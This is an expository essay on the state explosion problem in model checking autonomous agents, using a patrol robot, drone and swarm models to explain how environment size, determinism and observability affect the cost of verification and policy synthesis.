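# The state explosion problem in verifying autonomous agents across environments of varying size, observability and determinism

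## Agents, environments and exhaustive checking

Model checking is an automated method for deciding whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification. A model checker takes a description of the system and a property written in a formal language, then searches every situation the system can reach. It returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates the property. An autonomous agent, such as a robot or a program that chooses its own actions, is hard to check exhaustively because its behaviour depends on its surroundings, so the check has to cover every situation the agent can reach in every environment where it may operate. The number of these situations grows exponentially with the length of the description, which researchers call the state explosion problem.

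Before the 1980s, verifying a program mostly meant writing a proof by hand. The proof for even a very short program could fill a long paper, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall in *Model Checking*, the essays that accompanied their 2007 Turing Award. In 1981, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States replaced the proof with a search, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently proposed essentially the same method. Clarke and Emerson published their work as *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (1982). Emerson remembers the early reaction as mostly confusion. Logicians in the field were used to asking whether a formula has any model, while the new method checked only whether one given structure is a model of it.

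### The patrol robot

A patrol robot works on a floor of n × n cells. Walls separate some neighbouring cells, and k of these walls contain a door, either open or shut. One cell holds a charging dock and another the top of a staircase. In each step the robot waits or tries to move one cell north, east, south or west. If a wall or a shut door blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. A controller with m memory states chooses the moves.

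A state is a complete description of the agent's memory and its environment at one moment. For the robot, it consists of the occupied cell, the setting of every door and the controller's memory, which gives n² · 2ᵏ · m states. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* similarly counts six states for a thermostat that is either off or heating in a room that is cold, comfortable or hot. A state is complete only with respect to what the model includes. This model omits the robot's battery, so checking it cannot show whether the battery will run out.

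The smallest floor worth checking has n = 2 and k = 2. The robot starts in the north-west cell, and the dock is in the south-east cell. An upper door separates the dock from the north-east cell, and a lower door separates it from the south-west cell. There are no other obstacles and no stairs. With a memoryless controller (m = 1), this floor has 4 · 4 · 1 = 16 states.

### Running the agent and the environment together

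A transition system, or Kripke structure, consists of a set S of states, a start state s₀ in S, a relation R that contains the pair (s, t) whenever the system can step from s to t, and a labelling L that lists the basic facts true in each state, such as "dock" or "stairs". Every state has at least one successor, so every run goes on for ever, and a robot that has finished its work repeats its last state. The states and the possible steps between them form the state space.

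What happens next in an environment depends on the agent's action, so an environment alone is not yet a system of this kind. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. A policy can use the whole history of observations, which grows without limit. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed, finite memory, which keeps the combined system finite.

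A combined state (s, v) pairs an environment state s with a memory state v. The controller uses v and its observation of s to determine an action and the next memory state v′. The combined system then has a step from (s, v) to (s′, v′) for every s′ that the action can produce in s. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk evaluate plans on this cross product in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, and Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, calls a closely related construction the execution graph of the plan. If the environment has |S| states and the controller has m memory states, the product has |S| · m states. The controller fixes the agent's action in each combined state, so any branching in the product comes from the environment.

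### "Never" and "eventually"

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about runs. Its operator G means "always from now on" and F means "at some time from now on". Two formulas will do for most of what follows:

- G ¬stairs: the robot never stands at the top of the stairs.
- F dock: the robot eventually reaches the dock.

The first is a safety property and the second a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction precise by treating a property as a set of infinite runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, once the robot has been at the stairs, nothing it does later can satisfy G ¬stairs. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies it. For example, a robot that has wandered for a thousand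 steps can still dock. A finite path to the stairs is therefore enough to refute G ¬stairs, but only an infinite run can refute F dock. If a finite system violates F dock, at least one violating run consists of a finite path followed by a loop that repeats forever, and a model checker can print that path and loop as a counterexample.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot stays off the stairs until it docks" combines "never at the stairs before docking" with "docks eventually". A method that handled only one kind would therefore leave part of many ordinary requirements unchecked.

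These formulas describe single runs, and a policy satisfies a formula if all its runs do. Linear temporal logic (LTL) works this way. Computation tree logic (CTL) instead includes the choice of runs in the formula, with A for "on all futures" and E for "on some future". AF dock means that docking is inevitable, and EF dock means only that it is possible.

### The labelling algorithm

To check AF dock, a model checker first labels every state in which the robot is at the dock. Working backwards, it then labels every state whose successors all carry the label, and repeats this step until no more states gain the label. The property holds if the start state is labelled.

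Suppose the doors of the small floor never move and the robot follows an east-first policy. It goes east from the north-west cell, south from the north-east cell and east from the south-west cell, and waits at the dock. The first round labels the four dock states, one for each setting of the two doors. The second adds the north-east cell in the two settings with the upper door open, and the south-west cell in the two settings with the lower door open. The third adds the starting cell in the two settings with the upper door open, after which nothing changes. Ten of the 16 states now have the label. The starting cell lacks it in both settings with the upper door shut, and the counterexample is that the robot goes east and then pushes south against the shut door for ever.

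Sweeping over all the states in every round is wasteful, since there can be as many rounds as states. A better version stores how many of each state's successors still lack the label. Whenever a state gains the label, the algorithm subtracts one from the count of each predecessor, and a predecessor whose count reaches zero gains the label. The algorithm uses each step of the system once, so the work is proportional to the number of states and steps. The procedure for G ¬stairs is simpler. The algorithm labels the stairs, then repeatedly labels every state with at least one labelled successor. The policy is safe if the start never gains the label.

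A longer formula takes one such pass for each of its parts, starting with the innermost. The running time of Clarke and Emerson's original algorithm was quadratic in the number of states. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, reduced it to linear in both the size of the formula and the size of the state graph. For LTL, the running time is still linear in the size of the graph but exponential in the length of the formula, which is often tolerable because people write short formulas about large systems.

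Linear time is hard to improve on much, but the number of states can still grow too large to check. According to Emerson, basic checking, which stores every state separately, can handle about a million states. A robot with four memory states on a 10 × 10 floor with 11 doors has 819,200 states. Adding a twelfth door doubles that to 1,638,400, which is beyond Emerson's estimate.

### Checking a policy and finding one

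So far this section has covered verification, which checks an existing policy. Synthesis starts from the specification alone and looks for a policy that meets it. Under the definition that *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) uses, synthesis returns either a system that satisfies the formula or "unrealisable" if no such system exists.

On the small floor, when the upper door is shut and the lower one is open, a route to the dock exists but the east-first policy does not take it. If the robot can sense only its own cell, no rule that assigns one fixed action to each cell works in both this setting and its mirror image. One bit of memory is enough for a retrying controller, which goes east, tries the upper door and records that it has tried. If it is still in the north-east cell, it goes back west, then south, then east through the lower door. The combined system now has 32 states, and the labelling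 algorithm confirms that the robot docks in every setting with at least one open door. With both doors shut, the specification is unrealisable.

Verifying the retrying controller took one pass over 32 states, but finding it by brute force could mean trying far more candidates. A controller with m memory states on an n × n floor assigns one of five actions and one of m next memory states to each combination of memory state and cell, so there are (5m) to the power m · n² such controllers. With two memory states, that is 10⁸ controllers on a 2 × 2 floor and 10²⁰⁰ on a 10 × 10 floor. Good synthesis algorithms do not try controllers one by one, but Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, recall the classical results that synthesis still takes exponential time in the length of a CTL formula and doubly exponential time in the length of an LTL formula in the worst case.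 Checking a given machine against a CTL formula needs only memory polynomial in the length of the formula and the logarithm of the machine's size.

Synthesizing a policy is usually harder than evaluating a given one, but the difference depends on the kind of policy and on how the environment is described. Littman and colleagues studied stochastic environments in which the agent sees the state. If the description lists the states one by one, evaluating a given looping controller is easy, while finding a good one within a size limit is as hard as the satisfiability problem for Boolean formulas. Without the size limit, finding a policy takes only polynomial time, because the planner can choose the best action for each state and need not fit the choices into a few memory states. If the environment is instead described compactly, in terms of variables, evaluating a looping controller and finding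 a small one are in the same complexity class.

### Size, determinism and observability

Three features of the environment drive the cost of both tasks.

Size is the length of the description, measured by the numbers n, k and m for the robot, or more generally by the number of variables. *Agent Design Space* points out that a system of thirty yes-or-no variables has more than a billion states. A system can therefore be small in size but have an enormous state space.

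An environment is deterministic if each action has one outcome in each state, nondeterministic if an action can have several outcomes without probabilities, and stochastic if it can have several with known probabilities. Moving east is deterministic on a dry floor but nondeterministic on a wet one, where the wheels may slip and leave the robot where it was. If the wheels are known to slip one time in ten, the model becomes stochastic. It is then possible to calculate how likely the agent is to succeed, rather than only check whether it does. In an example from Littman and colleagues, digging a moat on a beach works half the time, and building a sand castle works with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. Two attempts at digging followed by one at building succeed with probability 0.4375, whereas a controller that loops until the castle stands succeeds with probability 1. A stochastic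 environment with actions is usually called a Markov decision process (MDP).

Observability is how much the agent can tell about the state. Rintanen calls an environment fully observable if the agent sees all the state variables, unobservable if it sees none, and partially observable in the general case. A robot with a live feed from every door has full observability, and one that senses only its own cell has partial observability. Without observations, a policy is a fixed list of moves, which can still work well. On the small floor, with its doors fixed, the list east, south, west, south, east takes a blind robot to the dock in every setting with an open door. Under partial observability, the agent or its planner has to reason with a belief state, which is what the agent can infer about the current state. A partially observable MDP is called a POMDP.

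The dimensions overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Agent Design Space* notes that a stochastic environment can be modelled as a deterministic one with hidden variables, which moves the uncertainty from the outcomes to the state. For example, instead of slipping at random, a robot's wheels slip exactly when there is a wet patch that the robot cannot see.

### An unknown environment as a variable that never changes

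An environment instance is one fully specified environment, for example one floor plan with one setting of its doors. If the doors of the small floor never move, there are four instances with four cells each, and a claim about the robot on "this floor, whatever the doors" covers a family of four environments. The 16 states of the earlier check already included that family as four groups, one for each door setting, with no steps between groups. The choice of instance is therefore a state variable whose value is unknown at the start and never changes.

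Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, prove a general form of this. They take a finite set of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but may differ in everything else, as when several experts disagree about how an endangered bird population behaves. They add to each state an index that identifies the environment. An adversary picks the index at the start, and it never changes. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, use this result as their definition, treating a set of environments as one model with several possible initial states. Both groups judge a policy by its performance in the worst environment rather than its average performance, because there may be no defensible probabilities for the environments and a good average can hide one bad case.

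The translation reduces observability, because the index is part of the state and the agent usually cannot see it. The agent can still rule out values of the index. For example, once the robot has pushed against the upper door without getting through, it can rule out every instance in which that door is open.

Keeping the variable fixed also matters. If the doors may change at every step, as long as one is always open, there are no more door settings than before. But no policy can then guarantee F dock, because the upper door can be shut whenever the robot is in the north-east cell, and the lower one whenever it is in the south-west cell. Brice and colleagues likewise note that models in which the environment may switch at each step can give needlessly pessimistic results for an environment that is unknown but fixed. An index with finitely many values can cover only a finite family, so a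 claim about floors of every size n needs other methods.

### A ladder of complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory they need in the worst case, as a function of the length of the input. The labelling algorithm is linear in the number of states, but a description in terms of variables can be exponentially shorter than the list of states, so the algorithm's running time can be exponential in the length of that description. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. The planning examples below come from Rintanen. They assume a compact description and, in all but the last entry, a goal that the agent must reach with certainty.

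- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if it receives a suitable certificate, such as a short plan.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and planning with deterministic actions from a known start is complete for it.
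- EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time, and planning with nondeterministic actions and full observability is complete for it.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, and planning with no observations and an uncertain start is complete for it.
- 2-EXP contains the problems solvable in doubly exponential time, 2 to the power of an exponential, and planning with nondeterministic actions and partial observability is complete for it.
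- An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm answers correctly on every input, and an example is whether any plan without observations reaches the goal with at least a given probability.

P is strictly smaller than EXP, so no algorithm solves an EXP-complete problem in polynomial time on every input. The relation between PSPACE and EXP affects whether a correct agent can be compact. Fearnley and colleagues proved that every satisfiable CTL specification has an implementation as a program of polynomial size if and only if PSPACE equals EXP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, in which case some satisfiable specifications have no short correct implementation.

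## Environment size and the growth of the state space

Adding a door to the patrol robot's floor adds one line to the description of the building and doubles the number of states. A joint state contains one state of every component, so the numbers of options multiply. Two doors have 4 joint settings, three have 8 and ten have 1,024. In general, n components with m states each have up to mⁿ joint states. (In this formula, n counts the components and m the states of each. Everywhere else, n is the side of the robot's floor and m the number of its controller's memory states.)

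The formula gives an upper limit because some combinations may never occur. For example, two robots on a 5 × 5 floor have 625 joint positions, but only 600 if they cannot share a cell. That restriction barely slows the growth, but others remove nearly all the combinations. If the doors never move and their setting is known, only one of the 2ᵏ settings needs to be checked. A model checker that explores outwards from the start state visits only the states that can occur.

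### Counting the patrol robot's states

The factors in n² · 2ᵏ · m grow at very different rates. The counts below assume four memory states per robot.

| Floor | Doors | Robots | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 1 | 409,600 |
| 20 × 20 | 10 | 1 | 1,638,400 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 2 | 163,840,000 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 1 | 419,430,400 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 2 | 167,772,160,000 |

Doubling the side length of the floor multiplies the number of states by four, as does adding two doors. Adding ten doors multiplies it by 1,024. Adding a second robot multiplies it by 400, because the second robot has its own position and memory but shares the doors with the first.

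Even the simplest labelling algorithm needs one bit per state to store the label. For one robot on the 10 × 10 floor, the labels take up 52 megabytes with 20 doors, 54 gigabytes with 30 and 55 terabytes with 40. A computer with a thousand times as much memory can therefore handle only about ten more doors.

### Short descriptions of large spaces

One state of the 10-door floor takes 19 bits: seven for the robot's cell, ten for the doors and two for the controller's memory. A system whose states take b bits can have up to 2ᵇ states, but its description may need only a few lines per bit. Computer scientists call such a description succinct.

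Modelling languages make succinct descriptions easy to write. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, to model drones that search a grid for hidden objects. In their model of two drones, they wrote the module for one grid cell in full and added each further cell with a single line that copies the module under new names. Each such line adds a variable that records whether a drone has searched the cell, which doubles the number of possible combinations of variable values.

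Verification is difficult because the state space can be far larger than the description that generates it. The labelling algorithm's running time is linear in the 419 million states of the 20-door floor, not in the few dozen lines that describe the building. Even the factor n² can make the space much larger than its description. An empty floor with a side of 1,000 cells has a million cells, but four digits specify its side.

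### Growth in published models

The state space of an ordinary drone search task grows quickly. Each state includes every drone's position and battery level and the set of cells already searched. The figures below are for missions with one hidden object, and battery capacity increases with grid size.

| Drones | Grid | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 4 | 403,298 | 1.2 seconds |
| 1 | 5 × 4 | 5,332,892 | 15 seconds |
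| 1 | 6 × 4 | 64,541,199 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 15,555,103 | 53 seconds |
| 2 | 5 × 4 | 293,118,691 | 18 minutes |
| 2, one may idle | 5 × 4 | 691,136,157 | 4.1 hours |

For one drone, each extra column of four cells multiplies the number of states by 12 or 13, close to the factor of 16 that four yes-or-no variables alone could produce. PRISM processed roughly 320,000 to 360,000 states per second on all three grids, so the time grew only because the state space did. In the largest model, the speed fell to about 47,000 states per second.

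The number of new variables does not always predict how much the state space grows. Giaquinta and colleagues added one yes-or-no variable to let a single drone switch its sensors between high and low power, and the 4 × 4 model grew 68-fold, to 27.6 million states. This is probably because a drone in low-power mode uses less battery and can cross a cell without searching it, which allows many combinations of position, battery level and searched cells that could not occur before.

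All these runs synthesise the best controller, so the models include every choice that a drone could make. Checking a fixed controller can require far fewer states. For a drone that sweeps a 7 × 4 grid row by row, the same team needed only about 200,000 states per model, although this grid is larger than any in the table. One reason is that the model only has to record how far the drone is along its route, not every cell it has searched. The team also kept each model small by fixing the positions of the two objects. They ran the checker once for each of the 378 possible placements and averaged the results. Each placement is an environment instance, and together the 378 models have about 76 million states.

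The state space grows faster still for robot swarms, because every robot adds its own position and internal state. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) checked whether an existing algorithm, which keeps a swarm together by radio contact, ensures that no robot stays disconnected for ever. Under this algorithm, a robot drives forward, turns round if it has too few neighbours in range, and makes a random turn once it has regained contact. Each robot has one of n² positions, four directions and two modes of motion, so r robots have (n² · 4 · 2)ʳ states. On a 5 × 5 grid that is 40,000 states for two robots and 8 million for three. On an 8 × 8 grid it is 262,144 for two and about 134 million for three. If the robots move one at a time, in an order that can change from round to round, the extra bookkeeping raises the last figure to 2.8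 billion.

With all robots moving at once, Dixon and colleagues checked each two-robot case in under a second on an ordinary PC. Cases with three robots took up to an hour on the 5 × 5 grid and longer on the 6 × 6 grid. The longer checks were worthwhile because the algorithm passed every test with two robots and failed every test with three. In one counterexample, two robots travel north together while the third heads south and loses contact. The third robot turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two are still in range of each other, so the algorithm does not make them turn back. The result confirmed a known flaw in the algorithm.

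*Verifiable and Scalable Mission-Plan Synthesis for Autonomous Agents*, by Gu, Enoiu and colleagues, found that the number of agents limits the search more than the number of places, as in the formula for the patrol robot. The study used a tool that searches exhaustively for a schedule by which self-driving trucks and a wheel loader can move all the stones in a quarry in time. The tool can handle up to 100 locations and tasks, but with four vehicles the search took more than five hours, and with five it ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. When the researchers instead learned a plan from random simulations and restricted the vehicles to it, the four-vehicle case took about three minutes. However, learning from too few simulations can miss a valid plan.

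Some planning problems have far more states than any of these examples. In *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025) tested a planner on a 13 × 13 map where a robot does not know which of 124 cells contain obstacles. The map has 169 · 2¹²⁴ states, or about 4 · 10³⁹. The formula has the same form as the patrol robot's, with unknown cells in place of doors.

### Why no method is fast on every instance

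These measurements come from particular tools, and a better algorithm might avoid visiting the states altogether. Complexity theory gives a reason to think that no algorithm can always do so:

1. Checking G ¬stairs means deciding reachability, that is, whether any run leads from the start to the stairs. Every model checker for safety properties therefore has to solve reachability problems.
2. The input is a succinct description, so a fast method is one whose running time is polynomial in the length of that description.
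3. Reachability in succinctly described systems is PSPACE-complete.
4. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem would make P equal to PSPACE.

It follows that, unless P = PSPACE, every correct method takes more than polynomial time on some descriptions.

A variant of the patrol robot shows why reachability is this hard. Suppose the robot works in a corridor of k cells, each with a cupboard door that it can see, open and shut from that cell. An open door stands for 1 and a shut door for 0, so the corridor is a computer memory of k bits. In each step the robot reads the door, sets it, moves one cell and updates its own memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works in the same way. If the controller sends the robot to the stairs exactly when the computation ends in "yes", then checking G ¬stairs determines the answer. Any problem that a computer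 can solve with polynomial memory can be encoded this way, and the description of the robot and its corridor stays polynomial in length.

The condition "unless P = PSPACE" remains necessary. NP lies between the two classes, so a proof that P = PSPACE would also prove P = NP. P versus NP was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

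A running time can also be more than polynomial without being exponential, such as 2 to the power of √b. To rule out such running times, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. The robot's floor can represent such a formula if the doors are fixed but unknown and each stands for one variable. The robot tests the doors by pushing against them and goes to the stairs only if every clause is true. Some door setting then leads it to the stairs exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

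The hypothesis is false. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n. An internal Claude model discovered the result, and a formal version exists in the proof language Lean. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. The argument from PSPACE-completeness still holds because it does not depend on the hypothesis, but it cannot establish that the worst case takes fully exponential time.

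The refutation has had no practical effect on checking so far. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

### Does polynomial memory solve the problem?

Because reachability is in PSPACE, a checker can in principle work in polynomial memory, without storing the state space. If only the robot can move the doors, each state has a single successor, so the checker can follow the one possible run and count the steps. On the 10-door floor it can stop after 409,600 steps, because by then some state must have recurred, and the run can only repeat itself from there. The current state and the counter take 19 bits each.

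If other people can move the doors too, runs branch and the checker needs a different method, which Walter Savitch published in 1970. To find out whether one state can reach another within 2ⁱ steps, the method tries every state as a midpoint. For each midpoint, it checks whether each half of the path can be completed within 2ⁱ⁻¹ steps, splitting the halves in the same way until only single steps remain. On the 10-door floor, there are 19 levels of splitting and the whole calculation fits into less than 200 bytes, but in the worst case it makes about 10¹¹² single-step checks. The labelling algorithm uses 51 kilobytes for its labels but finishes after one pass over the states and steps.

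Verification that uses only polynomial memory can therefore still take a huge amount of time. Even when there is only one run to follow, each extra door can double its length.

### Is the worst case typical?

A robot that uses cupboard doors as computer memory is unusual, so a hospital or an office may be much easier to check than the worst case suggests. The number of states is a poor guide to how hard it is to check a particular property. For example, if the robot can reach only three of the 20 doors, the other 17 cannot affect whether it reaches the stairs. Leaving them out reduces 419 million states to 3,200.

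A counting argument also gives a general reason to expect this kind of structure. A 1,000-bit description can specify at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different systems, but there are about 2 to the power of 7.6 million ways to give each of 409,600 states one successor. Nearly all of these systems have no short description, so the ones that people can write down are unusually regular. A checker may be able to use that regularity, although the corridor of cupboard doors shows that questions about a system with a short description can still be hard to answer.

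The objection is therefore right about many individual systems, but it does not refute the argument, which is only that every method is slow on some inputs. It also does not show that the growth of the state space is unusual. The drone and swarm tasks were ordinary ones, not designed to be difficult, and their models still grew almost as fast as the formulas allow.

Good performance in typical cases is also a weaker result than verification. The planner of Hoerger and colleagues handles the map of 4 · 10³⁹ states by simulating tens of thousands of possible futures before each move. It brought the robot to its goal in 94% of 200 trials, an impressive rate for a system that large. The other 12 runs failed, and even a sample with no failures could not show that F dock or G ¬stairs holds on every run.

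## Determinism: what uncertain outcomes add

Two floors with the same number of states can differ in how hard they are to check, depending on whether the robot's actions have predictable results. Suppose the lower door on the 2 × 2 floor is always open, but after each of the robot's steps a draught may leave the upper door open or shut, whatever its previous position. With a memoryless controller, this floor has eight states, one for each combination of cell and upper door position. It would have the same eight states if the upper door never moved, but then a robot that saw the door open could count on getting through it.

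A modeller can treat the same door as deterministic, nondeterministic or stochastic. It is deterministic if it never moves, or if it closes on a timer that the model includes. It is nondeterministic if it may close by itself at any step with unknown frequency, and stochastic if it closes with a given probability, such as one in five. The choice usually depends on what the modeller leaves out rather than on chance in the door itself. The lecture notes *Conditional planning* give the example of a robot that makes coffee for a research lab. Its designers may know who drinks coffee after lunch, but they can still model each request as nondeterministic, because the robot has to make the coffee either way. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) suggest in their course slides that the physical world is, for practical purposes, nondeterministic.

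### Runs and states

In a deterministic environment, a fixed deterministic policy has exactly one run from each starting state. If the door can move, the possible runs form a tree that branches at every step. With b outcomes per step, there are bᵗ runs of length t. A robot that waits in the north-west cell for 20 steps has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible runs, one for each way the door can move over those steps.

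Those million runs pass through only two states, because the robot stays put and the door is either open or shut. The labelling algorithm stores one label per state, so it processes together all the runs that reach the same state. If each action has b possible outcomes, the algorithm has at most b times as many steps to process. On the small floor, a fixed policy has 16 steps between the eight states instead of eight steps. Once the states fit into memory, checking a given policy therefore doesn't take much more computation in an uncertain environment. Merging runs like this is correct only if the future depends on the current state and not on how the system got there.

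### Checking a given policy

If the description is compact, the states may not fit into memory, but for a fixed policy and a "never" property, uncertain outcomes do not push the worst case into a harder complexity class. A single run that reaches the stairs refutes G ¬stairs. A procedure can therefore guess at each step how every door moves, and succeed if some series of guesses takes the robot to the stairs. It stores only the current state and a step counter, which fit in polynomial memory. Savitch's midpoint method does the same without guessing in roughly the square of that memory, which is still polynomial, so the problem stays in PSPACE. It was already PSPACE-complete in the deterministic corridor of cupboard doors.

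The argument also covers F dock. The procedure guesses a path to some state, remembers that state, and guesses a loop back to it, avoiding the dock throughout. *Reachability and Safety Games under TSO Semantics (Extended Version)* (2024) uses the same reasoning for two-player games on concurrent programs, where deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete if one player never has more than one move available. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a given looping controller in a compactly described environment is also PSPACE-complete, whether the environment is deterministic or stochastic.

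### The environment as an opponent

Finding a policy is different. In a deterministic environment with a known start, a policy amounts to one list of actions, which a procedure can guess one action at a time. If the door can move, the robot chooses an action, the door ends up open or shut, and the robot chooses again based on the result. The policy has to work for every outcome, just as it would if an opponent, rather than a draught, moved the door to keep the robot from its dock. Nau (2025), in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, draws such problems as AND/OR graphs. The planner needs one action that works at an OR branch and has to handle every outcome of that action at an AND branch.

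A small change to the labelling algorithm finds such policies. The planner first labels the dock states. In each round, it then labels every state in which at least one action leads to labelled states whatever the door does. On the floor with the draught, the first round starts from the two dock states and adds three more:

- the south-west cell with the upper door open or shut, because going east always reaches the dock
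- the north-east cell with the upper door open, because the robot can go straight through

The second round adds the starting cell in both settings, from which the robot can go south and then east. The third adds the north-east cell with the upper door shut, from which the robot can go back and around. All eight states then have labels, and the policy consists of the actions that led the algorithm to label them. If the lower door is locked instead, the algorithm labels only the dock states and the north-east cell with an open door, so no policy can guarantee docking from the starting cell.

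For a "never" property, the planner starts with all the permitted states and repeatedly removes those in which no action is sure to stay inside the remaining set. In an example from *Conditional planning*, an animal drinks at a river and eats at a pasture, with a desert in between. It grows hungrier and thirstier at every step and dies if either level reaches three. After two rounds of removals, the only policy that keeps the animal alive is to go back and forth between river and pasture forever. The same calculation solves the safety games in *Towards Neural-Guided Program Synthesis for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), where an agent must avoid losing states however its environment moves. The calculation takes time polynomial in the number of states.

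The number of states can be exponential in the size of a compact description, so these algorithms take exponential time. Deterministic planning avoids exponential memory by guessing one run. When outcomes are uncertain, one run is not enough, because the search must check every outcome of each guess and guess again after each outcome. Depth-first search has to store the current branch, which can be exponentially long.

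Rintanen uses alternating Turing machines to show that the worst case is this hard. At some steps, such a machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at others only if all of them do. Rintanen turns the first kind of step into a choice between several deterministic actions and the second into one action with several outcomes. In the corridor of cupboard doors, the robot would choose whether some doors are open or shut, and the draught would determine the rest. Alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems in EXP, so finding a policy is EXP-complete even when only strong plans, which never loop, count as solutions. Planning with uncertain outcomes therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals PSPACE.

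Two restrictions bring the problem back down to PSPACE. One is a polynomial limit on the number of actions, which means depth-first search only has to store a short branch. Littman (1997) proved this result for stochastic environments in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*. The other is a limit on the size of the controller, since a procedure can guess a small controller and check it in polynomial memory. The extra difficulty therefore comes from policies that may be too large to write down. Littman and colleagues use this point to argue for studying small plans, because knowing that a plan exists is of little use if no one can express it.

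### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

A guarantee against every outcome can be too much to ask for. Planning researchers therefore distinguish three kinds of plan, which differ in what they require of the runs:

- A weak plan reaches the goal on at least one run (EF dock). For example, the robot goes east, tries once to go south, and stops.
- A strong plan reaches the goal on every run (AF dock). For example, the robot goes south and then east through the lower door.
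- A strong cyclic plan never leads to a state from which it can no longer reach the goal (AG EF dock). For example, the robot goes east and pushes south until it gets through.

*Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) sets out these definitions in temporal logic, and *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) presents a planner for all three. Every strong plan is also strong cyclic, but a strong plan has an upper limit on its number of steps. Memory can turn a retrying plan into a strong one. Nau describes an agent that tries a door twice and then goes to another. On the small floor, a robot that does this docks after at most six steps, but it has to remember how often it has tried the door, because the door looks the same each time.

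If the lower door is locked, the strong cyclic plan is the best available. To find one, a planner starts with all the states from which docking is possible. It then keeps only those with a path to the dock along which no action can lead out of the set, and repeats this until the set stops changing. In this case, all eight states remain. If the shut door may also jam permanently, the planner first removes the jammed states outside the dock, then the states in which the door is shut and might jam. Finally, it removes the starting cell with the door open, since the door may close while the robot goes east, and the robot's retrying plan is then only a weak one.

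A strong cyclic plan succeeds only if the door is open on at least one attempt. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) state this condition exactly in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (FOND means "fully observable non-deterministic"). A run is fair if, whenever the agent takes an action infinitely often in the same state, each possible outcome of that action follows infinitely often. A strong cyclic plan reaches the goal on every fair run, whereas a strong plan reaches it on every run. Assuming fairness is reasonable if a draught shuts the door, but not if the latch is broken or a person holds the door shut whenever the robot comes near.

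A real building may contain both kinds of door, so a single fairness assumption for all actions is often wrong. The planner of Rodriguez and colleagues lets the modeller specify fairness separately for each action and attach conditions to it. For example, the modeller can assume that repeatedly pushing a door will eventually open it, as long as the robot does not keep pressing the button that closes it.

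Fairness also has a probabilistic meaning, which *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) distinguishes from the one above. For a goal such as F dock, the two agree: a finite-state policy reaches the goal on every fair run exactly when it reaches it with probability 1, provided every outcome has some positive probability. For more complicated goals they can differ. Suppose the door repeats the pattern open, open, shut, shut for ever. Open and shut each follow both open and shut infinitely often, so the run is fair, but the door never stays open for three steps in a row. If fixed probabilities governed the door, it would eventually stay open that long with probability 1. Aminof and colleagues found that several published planning algorithms were based on a confusion of the two meanings and were correct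 only for the probabilistic one.

### Environments that depend on their history

If a door locks after its fifth use, the current state doesn't determine what can happen next unless it includes a count of the uses. Dunne and Wooldridge studied agents in environments where the outcome may depend on the whole history, and Stewart extended their work in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*. Each environment consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and a program that reads the history so far and returns the possible next states. The listed states describe only the visible part of the situation, and the rest is in the history. The design problem is to decide whether some agent is sure to reach a goal state, or sure to avoid all the bad states.

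If the agent may take any number of actions, no algorithm can solve this problem in general. The history can record the computation of an arbitrary program, so the answer can depend on whether that program ever halts. If the task is to reach a goal, a search will find a suitable agent if one exists, but may run forever if none does. If the task is to avoid bad states, no search is guaranteed to find a suitable agent whenever one exists.

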